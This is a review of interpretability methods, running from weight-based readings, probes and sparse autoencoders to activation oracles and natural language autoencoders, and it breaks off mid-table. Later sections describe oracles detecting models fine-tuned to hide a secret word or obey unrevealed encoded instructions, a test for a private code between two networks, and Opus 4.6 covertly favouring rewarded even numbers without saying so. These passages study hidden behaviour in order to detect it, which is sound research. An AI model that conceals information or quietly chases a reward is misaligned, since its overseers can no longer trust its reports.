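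The smallest singular values of a weight matrix may also reflect what the model learned, so starting with the largest, as most readings do, may be a mistake. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the weights of BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B with what random matrix theory predicts for untrained weights, and finds clear departures among both the smallest and the largest singular values. Where the weights depart from the prediction, the singular directions overlap with the main directions of the model's activations, which suggests that the model learned something there. Some types of matrix stay close to their random starting point, so they may contain little learned structure to read.

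*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) decomposes the unembedding matrix. One side of this matrix corresponds to tokens, so the decomposition gives groups of tokens without further projection. GPT-OSS-120B has groups for software terms and for the vocabulary of formal specifications. The most coherent group in Gemma 2 2B consists of words spelled with the long s of early printed books. A related score, also calculated from the weights alone, identified a known "glitch token" in GPT-OSS-120B, a vocabulary entry associated with erratic behaviour.

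Miyashita suggests using this as a safety check before release, partly because some groups in Qwen2.5 1.5B contained words too offensive to print, both before and after instruction training. But a group of tokens in the final matrix shows only that the model could easily select them together. How often it does depends on the activations that reach the matrix. Miyashita's measure of coherence also compares the tokens' vectors in the same matrix that produced the groups. Tokens at the top of a singular direction all point partly along that direction, so some of their similarity comes from how they were selected.

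### Layers that allow an exact reading

Projections and SVD treat a feed-forward layer's two matrices separately because a nonlinear function sits between them. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, remove that function. A bilinear layer multiplies the input by two different matrices and then multiplies the two results together, entry by entry:

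ordinary layer: output = W₂ · f(W₁ x)

bilinear layer: hidden values = (W x) ⊙ (V x)

Here f is the nonlinear function and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each output of a bilinear layer is a weighted sum of products of two input entries. The weights for one output form a symmetric matrix B, and the output is xᵀ B x. Eigendecomposition then rewrites it exactly as

output = λ₁ (v₁ · x)² + λ₂ (v₂ · x)² + …

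where each v is a direction in the input and each λ gives its effect. For example, suppose an output is x₁ times x₂, so it's large only when both features are present. It equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². The layer responds positively when the features agree and negatively when they differ, and this holds for every possible input.

Pearce and colleagues find that a few eigenvectors often capture most of the structure in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models, and that bilinear layers perform competitively with ordinary ones. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), notes that features found this way don't necessarily activate sparsely, so many could be active on the same input. The exact reading works only for models built with bilinear layers, and even then it covers one layer at a time and leaves out attention and normalisation.

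### Where the products break down

In ordinary models, nonlinear functions prevent readers from tracing most of the path from input to output through the weights alone. Elhage and colleagues estimate that feed-forward layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many attention heads exchange information with those layers, so attention tables alone can explain less than the remaining third. Projecting a stored vector shows what it promotes, but predicting when the model uses it requires following earlier layers through their nonlinear functions.

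A related problem is that the output-value table is computed as if every head received token embeddings, but a head in layer 20 receives a stream that 19 layers have already changed. Elhelo and Geva tested this with names that span several tokens, which the model has to assemble before a head can use them. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the table predicted the head's outputs about as well as, or better than, it did for single tokens. The assumption seems to hold reasonably well for these relations, though GPT-4o found patterns in only 20% to 60% of heads in the early and last layers, compared with 60% to 96% in between.

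Dar and colleagues leave out normalisation, arguing that it changes the length of an update but not its direction. This is a fair defence for ranking the tokens for one vector, but a weaker one for comparing the sizes of different components' contributions.

Features that share directions may be a deeper problem. Elhage and colleagues note that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many feed-forward units as the residual stream has dimensions, so the model probably has to store many features in overlapping directions. SVD returns only perpendicular directions, and never more of them than the matrix has dimensions, so some are likely to be mixtures of features. When two singular values are equal, SVD doesn't give unique directions for them, because any rotation of the pair is equally valid. Some researchers instead split the weights into components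 that they train, as the interpretability company Goodfire did for a language model with 67 million parameters, but the explanation is then no longer built only from the model's own weights.

### Comparison with shuffled matrices

In an appendix to their paper on the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues tested how much meaning these projections contain. They projected weights from Pythia 125M into the vocabulary and used a separate set of word embeddings to measure how similar the top tokens were to one another. They then repeated the test after shuffling the matrices' entries. Left and right singular vectors are the directions on the two sides of a matrix.

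| Projected weights | Logit lens, real | Logit lens, shuffled | Tuned lens, real | Tuned lens, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-value product, left singular vectors | 0.0745 | 0.0698 | 0.1240 | 0.1164 |
| Output-value product, right singular vectors | 0.1164 | 0.0695 | 0.1667 | 0.1157 |
| Feed-forward input matrix, singular vectors | 0.0745 | 0.0689 | 0.1193 | 0.1163 |
| Feed-forward input matrix, columns | 0.0864 | 0.0689 | 0.1564 | 0.1262 |
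| Feed-forward output matrix, singular vectors | 0.0728 | 0.0691 | 0.1196 | 0.1163 |
| Feed-forward output matrix, rows | 0.0796 | 0.0688 | 0.1630 | 0.1532 |

(The paper also lists query-key products, but their real scores are identical to the output-value scores under both lenses. This looks like a copying error, so the table omits them.)

With the logit lens, the right singular vectors of the output-value product score 67% above their shuffled version. The other five rows score only 5% to 25% above theirs. The tuned lens raises the scores for real and shuffled matrices alike, so without the shuffled control it would seem to reveal far more than it does. The paper says the gap between real and shuffled matrices is consistently larger with the tuned lens, but it is slightly smaller in three of these six rows.

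Even in the best row, most singular vectors of the output-value product were no more interpretable than random ones, and a few that scored much higher raised the average. Both lenses performed poorly in preliminary experiments on larger models.

Supporters of weight reading have some grounds for discounting these results. The automatic score sometimes misses groups that share a grammatical role and can't detect a list that makes sense only as a whole. Geva and colleagues' human readers found a larger gap between real and random vectors, although they studied different models. Elhelo and Geva's removal experiments also don't depend on whether a list of words looks coherent. Elhelo and Geva started with a known relation and searched for heads that implement it, which can succeed even if most directions in the model are unreadable. Someone who picks a direction at random and tries to name it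 is much less likely to succeed, and should check the result against a shuffled matrix before relying on it.

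## The case for training probes, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A model has to use its output vocabulary only at the end, and its training doesn't reward it for storing intermediate results in that format. A layer can use any direction to record that "keys" is plural, as long as later layers read from that direction. The later layers learned these formats from data, and supporters of trained explainers argue that researchers have to learn them from data too.

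A clear example is a model trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of legal moves, with no rules or mention of a board. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. Knowing where the discs are would help it predict legal moves, but no token means "a white disc on C4", so a logit lens on this model can only list moves.

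A language model's vocabulary is far richer, so a lens will often show a suitable word. But no single token means "the subject of this sentence is plural". The lens might show "are", which is a consequence of the plural subject.

### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers that take readings throughout a network. The readings don't affect the model, so they see no harm in giving the probes trainable parameters of their own.

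For a yes-or-no property such as "the subject is plural", a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a vector of the same length, b is an offset, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is −log p when the right answer is yes and −log(1 − p) when it is no, averaged over the labelled examples. Suppose h = (2, 1), w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5. Then w · h + b is 1.5 and p is 0.82. The loss is 0.20 if the subject really is plural and 1.70 if it is singular. Each training step moves w towards the activations of "yes" examples and away from those of "no" examples, and it moves further when the probe was more wrong. The loss has no false minima where training could get stuck, so the result depends on the data and very little on the training run.

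The weight vector w is a direction, and w · h measures how far the activation extends along it. Researchers often reuse w to edit the model, by adding some of it to an activation or subtracting some. But w is only the direction that best separates the labelled examples, so if plural subjects in the data tend to come in longer sentences, w may include some of the direction for sentence length.

A probe measures how easily information can be extracted from an activation, not how much information the activation contains. Alain and Bengio trained probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, to name the object in a picture. The error rate fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% near the end of the network. Later layers can't contain more information about the picture than the input does, so the error rate fell because they represented the information in a format that made the answer easier to extract.

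Researchers restrict probes to linear functions so that the probe can do little of this extraction itself. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason for choosing a linear limit. A typical layer begins with a linear step, so a single neuron in the next layer can pick up a property that the model stores along a direction. The model would need more than one step to read a property stored in a nonlinear format. A linear probe is therefore limited to roughly what the next layer could read immediately.

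In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes Pimentel and colleagues' argument against the restriction, which is that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much an activation reveals about a property. Using the most complex probe is reasonable if the question is whether the property can be decoded at all. It is less helpful for learning what form the model stores the property in, as Othello-GPT illustrates.

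*Emergent World Representations* found that linear probes did poorly at reading the board from Othello-GPT's activations, while probes with a hidden layer did well. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then changed the labels to whether each disc belonged to the player about to move.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at layer 6 |
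|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white or empty | 74.8% |
| With a hidden layer | Black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

Always guessing the likeliest state of each square gives 61.8%, and linear probes on a model with random weights reach about 35%. The trained model evidently stores discs as "mine" and "yours". Converting these to "black" and "white" requires knowing whose turn it is and swapping the answer on every other move. A linear probe can't do this because it only computes a weighted sum. The more flexible probe has a hidden layer that can, so it was probably doing the conversion itself.

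Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses these directions. They added a probe's direction to the residual stream at every layer to flip a disc from "yours" to "mine", then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.7 without the edit to 0.10 with it. In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report that seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, also learn the layout of the board.

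The weakness of probes is that someone has to think of the right labels. A researcher who tried only "black" and "white" would have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't store the board linearly.

### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property that a model represents. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap.

Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to squeeze five features into two dimensions. When the features were on most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was off 90% of the time, it stored all five, as the points of a regular pentagon:

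f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0.31, 0.95), f₃ = (−0.81, 0.59), f₄ = (−0.81, −0.59), f₅ = (0.31, −0.95)

To read a feature, multiply the activation by its direction entry by entry and add the results.

| Features that are on | Reading for f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ | f₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| f₁ and f₃ | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only f₁ is on, the readings for the other features are false, but a neuron that ignores anything below 0.4 will get all five features right. When f₁ and f₃ are on together, the strongest reading is for f₂, which is off. Such mistakes do little harm if they are rare. If each feature is on 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are on together only about 2% of the time. Larger models can represent many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number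 of dimensions.

Superposition makes the raw weights hard to read because a weight matrix determines what happens to every direction in the plane, including directions that never occur in the activations. A reader can't tell from a 2 × 2 matrix that five directions matter, or which five. But most activations lie along one of those five directions, so an explainer that fits its parameters to activations can find them.

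Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but this can happen even when a model has enough neurons for all its features. Methods designed to undo superposition can also find interpretable features even when there is no superposition, so finding such features doesn't confirm the hypothesis.

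### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE looks for these directions without labels. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of strengths a, and its decoder rebuilds h from them:

a = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is one dictionary entry. Researchers also call it a feature, hoping that it matches one of the model's own features. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the active entries, and λ sets the balance between them.

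If the dictionary contains the five pentagon directions, the SAE can rebuild the activation (1, 0) exactly from f₁ at strength 1, or from f₂ and f₅ at strength 1.62 each. The total strength is 1 for the first and 3.24 for the second, so the loss is lower for f₁ alone, which is the right answer. But when f₁ and f₃ are on together at strength 1, their sum is exactly 0.62 times f₂, so the loss is lower for f₂ alone, which is wrong. No other reader could do better here, because f₁ and f₃ together produce the same activation as f₂ at strength 0.62.

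The penalty lets an SAE lower its loss without increasing sparsity, by shrinking a and lengthening the decoder's columns, so researchers usually fix the columns' length at one. The penalty also pulls every strength below its true value. With λ = 0.2, the loss in the example is lowest when f₁ has a strength of 0.9. Some newer SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest entries.

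To label an entry, researchers run the SAE over a large set of texts, collect the passages where the entry is strongest, and ask a person or a language model what those passages have in common. The label therefore describes what activates the entry, which may differ from how the entry affects the model's output.

### Transcoders

SAEs describe activations but not the steps between them. Suppose a researcher has one SAE before a feed-forward layer and another after it, and wants to know how a feature in the first affects a feature in the second. The path runs through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the effect depends on everything else in the activation, and a measurement on one text may not hold for another.

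A transcoder replaces the layer with a sparse one. If x is the input to the feed-forward layer and y is its actual output, then

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec a + b_dec

loss = |y − ŷ|² + λ (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

A transcoder differs from an SAE only in that it takes one vector and has to produce another. This doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares the two on the feed-forward layers of FLUX.1, an image generator, using the same architecture and training setup. In all six comparisons, transcoders matched the SAEs or did slightly better at the same sparsity.

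*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses the new layer to connect features. Let d be the decoder column of a feature in an early layer and e the encoder row of a feature in a later one. The early feature adds its strength times d to the residual stream, and the later feature multiplies the stream by e. Leaving normalisation aside, the direct contribution of one to the other is

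contribution = (strength of the early feature) × (e · d)

If d = (0.6, 0.8) and e = (1.5, 0.5), then e · d is 1.3 on every text. The early feature contributes 2.6 to the later one on a text where its strength is 2, and 0.65 where its strength is 0.5. The same calculation works for attention heads, with two more steps. If a head carries the feature from "keys" to "cabinet", d is first multiplied by the head's value and output matrices, and the result is scaled by the head's attention weight from "cabinet" to "keys".

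This restores something like the weight tables that researchers build from a model's own matrices, except that the rows and columns are trained features instead of tokens. Researchers can also connect a feature directly to the vocabulary by multiplying e by the embedding matrix, which gives a list of the tokens that most strongly turn the feature on. In one of the paper's examples, that list pointed to Polish surnames.

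Fixed weights between learned features can be misleading. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found large weights between features that never occur together, as expected when millions of features share one residual stream. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest weights connected it to unrelated features. The connections made more sense after they scaled each weight by how often and how strongly the two features were active together. This scaling requires data, so the analysis no longer relies on weights alone. The scaling can also rank connections highly when their fixed weights are tiny.

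### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can help reconstruct the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed output of layer 5, for example, is the sum of the contributions from features in layers 1 to 5. Training minimises the total reconstruction error across all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty levels off for strongly active features, which brings it closer to a count of active features.

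Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Cross-layer transcoders replaced this chain with features in the first layer. If the model does pass the concept from layer to layer, however, the shorter explanation is inaccurate. Cross-layer transcoders also need many more parameters. By a formula in Barez and colleagues, a full set for Llama 3.1 8B with a dictionary 16 times the model's width would have about 150 billion, almost nine times as many as a set of ordinary transcoders.

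Replacing every feed-forward layer with the transcoder's version gives a replacement model. The best replacement for an 18-layer language model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence. Small errors in early layers add up in later ones.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They hold the attention shares and normalisation divisors fixed at their values from the original run. At each layer and position, they also add an error term, equal to the true output minus the rebuilt one. The local model then matches the original exactly, but only because of the error terms. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that these terms are specific to one input, so the match doesn't extend to any other.

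With everything else fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions. The researchers draw these contributions as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. Each arrow is a contribution, calculated as above. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts of the graph. By default, this keeps about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

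For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has two main routes. One combines the last digits, through a feature for "6 plus 9", and determines that the answer ends in 5. The other estimates the rough size of the sum. Together they give 95. When the researchers reversed the features for a last digit of 6, the model answered 98, so only the last digit changed.

Error terms have no incoming arrows, so an explanation can't be traced back past one. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a variant that lets layers share a budget of active features, scores 0.617, compared with 0.577 for a version with a fixed quota per layer. Even at 0.617, more than a third of the influence comes from errors. The problem can be much worse on unusual prompts. When someone asked Haiku for malware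 in scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

Because attention is held fixed, the graph also doesn't show why a head attends to a particular word. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that a head attended to that earlier "Sally" because the previous word was "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that older work on attention weights could explain this, so on such prompts the newer method may be a step backwards.

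### Reading trained features through the model's own weights

Researchers often combine the two approaches. Nanda and colleagues needed a trained probe to find the direction that represents an empty square in Othello-GPT, then used the model's own matrices to explain where that direction comes from. They passed the embedding of each move through the value and output matrices of the first layer's heads and compared the result with the probe's "empty" direction for that square. The average cosine similarity was −0.862, where −1 means exactly opposite. The heads write a direction that means "someone has played here", and the "empty" direction is roughly the opposite.

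The unembedding matrix can also help label SAE features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, apply the logit lens to each feature's decoder column in Gemma 2, keep the top 20 tokens, and use this list to calculate two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in the list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how far the model's probabilities shift towards the listed tokens.

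Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. A layer 8 feature with "primary" at the top of its list has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it eventually makes the model repeat "school". A layer 22 feature for "hair" has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it to the right strength makes the model write fluent sentences that mention hair.

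Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score helps with steering, or pushing a model's text towards a chosen concept. SAEs had earlier ranked poorly on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B, and higher numbers are better.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
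| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper describes the gain as two- to threefold, which is roughly right against AxBench's figures. Against the paper's own unfiltered results, the filter improves the score by 86% at layer 20 but only 21% at layer 31, so some of the gain over AxBench must come from other differences in the setup. Prompting still scores about twice as high as the best SAE result.

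Labels are also better when they are based partly on how a feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that combining this evidence with the texts that activate the feature gave better descriptions than either source alone.

These readings work best near the network's input and output. In Gemma 2, features in the first half mostly match the tokens that activate them, and features in the last third match the tokens they promote. Features in between tend to score low on both, as expected if the middle layers store intermediate results in their own format. Ameisen and colleagues label such features using the texts that activate them, their effects on the output and their neighbours in the graph. They made mistakes even for arithmetic when they relied on the texts alone. They thought a feature for "6 plus 9"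 meant "the sum ends in 5", because a 5 followed wherever the feature was active.

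## The case for training a language model to describe activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that lenses and SAEs can express an interpretation only as a weighted sum of items from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose a user writes in English and the model infers that the user's first language is Russian. A lens or the label of an SAE entry might give "Russian", but so could a plan to answer in Russian or a Russian name earlier in the text. A model trained to describe activations can write a sentence that distinguishes these cases.

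The researchers who developed the Jacobian lens also trained a language model when they wanted whole phrases. Their model, the Oracle Lens, writes a description of an activation inserted into its input. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests it on the open model Qwen3.6 27B.

Patchscopes and SelfIE produce sentences without any training, so supporters of training also have to show that untrained models do this badly. Models normally receive token embeddings, so an activation from the middle of a network is a strange input. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave such activations to an untrained copy of the target model, it wrote nonsense. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case, in which Llama 3.1 8B described its own SAE features. Its descriptions scored 40 before training and 76 after, on a 100-point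 scale of similarity to reference labels.

### LatentQA

The obvious obstacle to training is that nobody has a collection of activations with correct descriptions attached. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, get around this by controlling what the activations should contain. They give the target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, followed by a conversation. Another language model writes the instruction along with questions and answers about it. A second copy of the target, called the decoder, then receives the target's activations and a question, and learns to write the answer:

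loss = −log p(answer | activations, question)

Pan and colleagues say that training a language model to describe activations is like teaching it about images with questions and answers. Their dataset has 16,732 items. They take activations from layer 15 of the target model and insert them at layer 0 of the decoder.

For some items, the decoder receives activations from the conversation but not from the instruction. It can't recover the instruction's wording from the instruction's own activations, so it has to learn how the instruction affects the activations of later tokens. The trained decoder outperformed Patchscopes and linear probes on the paper's tests.

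Barez and colleagues agree that this training deals with the unfamiliar-input problem in Patchscopes, but they question how well the learned mapping generalises. Every answer in the dataset comes from something a researcher put in the prompt, while an investigator usually wants to know things that nobody put there.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested whether a decoder with more varied training could answer questions far from anything in its training data. An oracle's prompt gives the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens (one for each activation) and a question. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds each activation to the residual stream at its placeholder:

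h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's own activation, v is the target's, and |h| is the length of h. If h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 20), the program shrinks v to (0, 5) to match h's length of 5, then adds it to h to get (3, 9). This rescaling lets the oracle take vectors of any size, including the difference between two activations. Pan and colleagues replaced the placeholder's activation outright, but Karvonen and colleagues found that this made the activations grow too large during training.

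The oracle trains on about a million examples of three kinds:

| Training data | What the oracle has to do | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA conversations | Answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" | The instruction in the prompt |
| Seven classification datasets | Answer yes or no, for example to "Is this statement true?" | Existing labels |
| Nearby text | Write the 1 to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations | The text itself |

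Nearby text needs no labels, so researchers can produce as much of it as they like. Training on it also seems to teach an oracle something that training on questions doesn't. On most measures, a mixture with 60% nearby text beat one of the same size, 400,000 examples, made up entirely of questions and classification. Training also takes little computing by the standards of the field. An oracle for Qwen3 8B took 10 hours of computing on an H100, a data-centre chip, and then needed no further training to answer new questions.

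The hardest tests use models that withhold information. In one, Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to help a user guess a word without saying it. The word isn't in the prompt, and the oracle's training included no activations from fine-tuned models. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The oracle's lead was smaller, 59% compared with 52%, in a test where a fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B followed encoded instructions that it wouldn't reveal. The oracle also beat the earlier methods at identifying the gender a model had learned to assume for its user.

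These comparisons leave out methods that need no access to the model's internals. The best of these has the model complete a user message that begins with words like "The secret is", and it beat the oracle on one of the three tasks.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried a test that Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues had designed to detect verbalizers that only recover the input text. They fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people, gave each model only a name, and asked the oracle about details such as the person's favourite food. For the open models, the oracle's accuracy rose from about 5% without training to 14% with the full training data. For Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%, but the choice of training data made no clear difference. The 14% may be low partly because the facts were not firmly present in the target models' activations. These models answered open-ended questions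 about the people correctly over 80% of the time, but fell to near chance when the same questions required a yes or no.

### Better questions and more activations

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think the LatentQA questions make poor training data. The activations often don't contain the answers, so an oracle can lower its loss by guessing or giving vague answers. They instead use reasoning written by the target model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits each piece in two and writes a question about the second part. It aims for questions that are hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations. An oracle that has only learned to recover the text should do badly on them.

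They also used the target model's own writing instead of web pages for the nearby-text task, gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the length of the added vectors. Together, the four changes raised the score on AObench, the group's new set of tests, from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero corresponds to guessing. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. Bauer and colleagues still describe the gain in capability as marginal, and put more weight on the oracle being less vague and easier to use.

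Some earlier oracles may have been better than their scores suggested. One scored exactly 50% at detecting flattery, which is chance, because it nearly always answered "No". But it gave "Yes" a higher probability when flattery was present, and it scored 0.83 on a measure based on those probabilities, where 0.5 is chance. Oracles can also score higher when they are given more activations. On questions such as why Qwen3 8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, an oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the final activation and 2.10 from the last 50. Qwen3 8B itself scored below 2.10 when it answered the same questions from the full text.

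*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle answers in a plain sentence, with no measure of confidence. To address this, Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers from a single activation on the secret-word task and kept a word only if at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter, so it also discarded more than half of the correct answers.

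### Natural language autoencoders

An NLA learns without questions and answers, by putting an activation into words and rebuilding it from them. If h is the activation and z the description, then

z = verbalizer(h)

ĥ = reconstructor(z)

loss = |h − ĥ|²

with every activation scaled to length one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which compares this loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the NLA gets 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7.

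The verbalizer is prompted to write four or five short passages describing a vector, and the activation replaces one token's embedding in that prompt. The reconstructor then reads the description inside a second fixed prompt. Its activation at the last token is that of a model that has just read a description, so it differs from the activation the NLA needs to rebuild. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives this as the reason for the final affine map, which converts the reconstructor's activation into a reconstruction of the original.

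Training begins with a warm start, because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers cut texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. The verbalizer learns to write this description from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description. After this stage, the reconstructions usually explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

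The two networks then train together, but by different methods. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. It predicts the activation from a description, and each training step moves its prediction closer to the true activation. The verbalizer can't learn this way because it affects the loss only through the words it chooses, and a choice between words has no derivative. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, which makes descriptions more likely when they get a higher reward, and the reward is higher when the reconstruction error is lower. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation. If their errors are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. Training also penalizes the verbalizer for drifting too far from readable text.

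By the end of training, the NLAs in the paper explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. For Gemma 3 27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 H100s and raised the fraction explained from 0.38 to 0.71.

The loss doesn't require the description to be true or even to be in English. The two networks could have developed a private code, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. The warm start is probably a large part of the reason, since some early runs without it degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. But it also leaves the descriptions in the style of Claude's summaries throughout training, and the researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce biases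 they haven't measured.

As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more informative. On five tests where the researchers knew some of what the activation should contain, scores rose during training for all three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. Fine-tuning a verbalizer on the LatentQA data also produced a working oracle, but an oracle that had first trained on nearby text was often about as good and needed less compute.

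Chalnev independently developed a similar method, whose results suggest more caution about what the loss rewards. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. Chalnev took the 95.7% result mainly as a sign that the two networks were working together, not as evidence that the descriptions were good.

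NLAs also seem to work on fine-tuned versions of the model they were built for. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses them to describe how fine-tuning changed a model's activations, again with models that hide a secret word. The descriptions rarely mention the wrong secret unless it is a generic word. For Qwen2.5 7B, "book" appears in 40% of the descriptions of models with a different secret, so finding it in the description of a model whose secret is "book" is only weak evidence that the NLA detected the secret.

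### Editing a description to change a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the content of a description affects what the model does. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet's first line, which ends in "grab it". The model usually ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit. If the model is planning its rhyme at that point, changing the plan should change the second line.

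They edited the description by hand, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them, Δ, gave a direction from rabbit to mouse. They then added this direction to the model's real activation at the line break:

h → h + α |h| · Δ / |Δ|

When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in about equal numbers. The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%. Some of the other lines were barely coherent, including one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the entire activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

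Since the edit put the word "mouse" into the description, the direction might make the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asks for an odd number, but the system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) contains a formula that rewards even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's description and steered with the difference. This made odd answers more common than steering with a random direction did, even though the edit didn't change the numbers.

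This is better evidence that the description had captured something the model uses. However, the behaviour changes with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model. Both experiments also test only the main theme of a description. In the poetry example, the NLA also quoted an introductory line that wasn't in the prompt, and successfully changing the rhyme isn't evidence for details like that.

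### Whether a model explains itself best

An explainer that starts as a copy of the target already processes activations in the target's format. Li, Guo and colleagues tested how much this helps by training several models to explain the same target, with the results of other interpretability methods as the correct answers. In the main experiment, the explainers learned to describe SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B given only each feature's direction. The researchers then tested the explainers on new features and on whole activations, neither of which had appeared in training.

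| Explainer | New SAE features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
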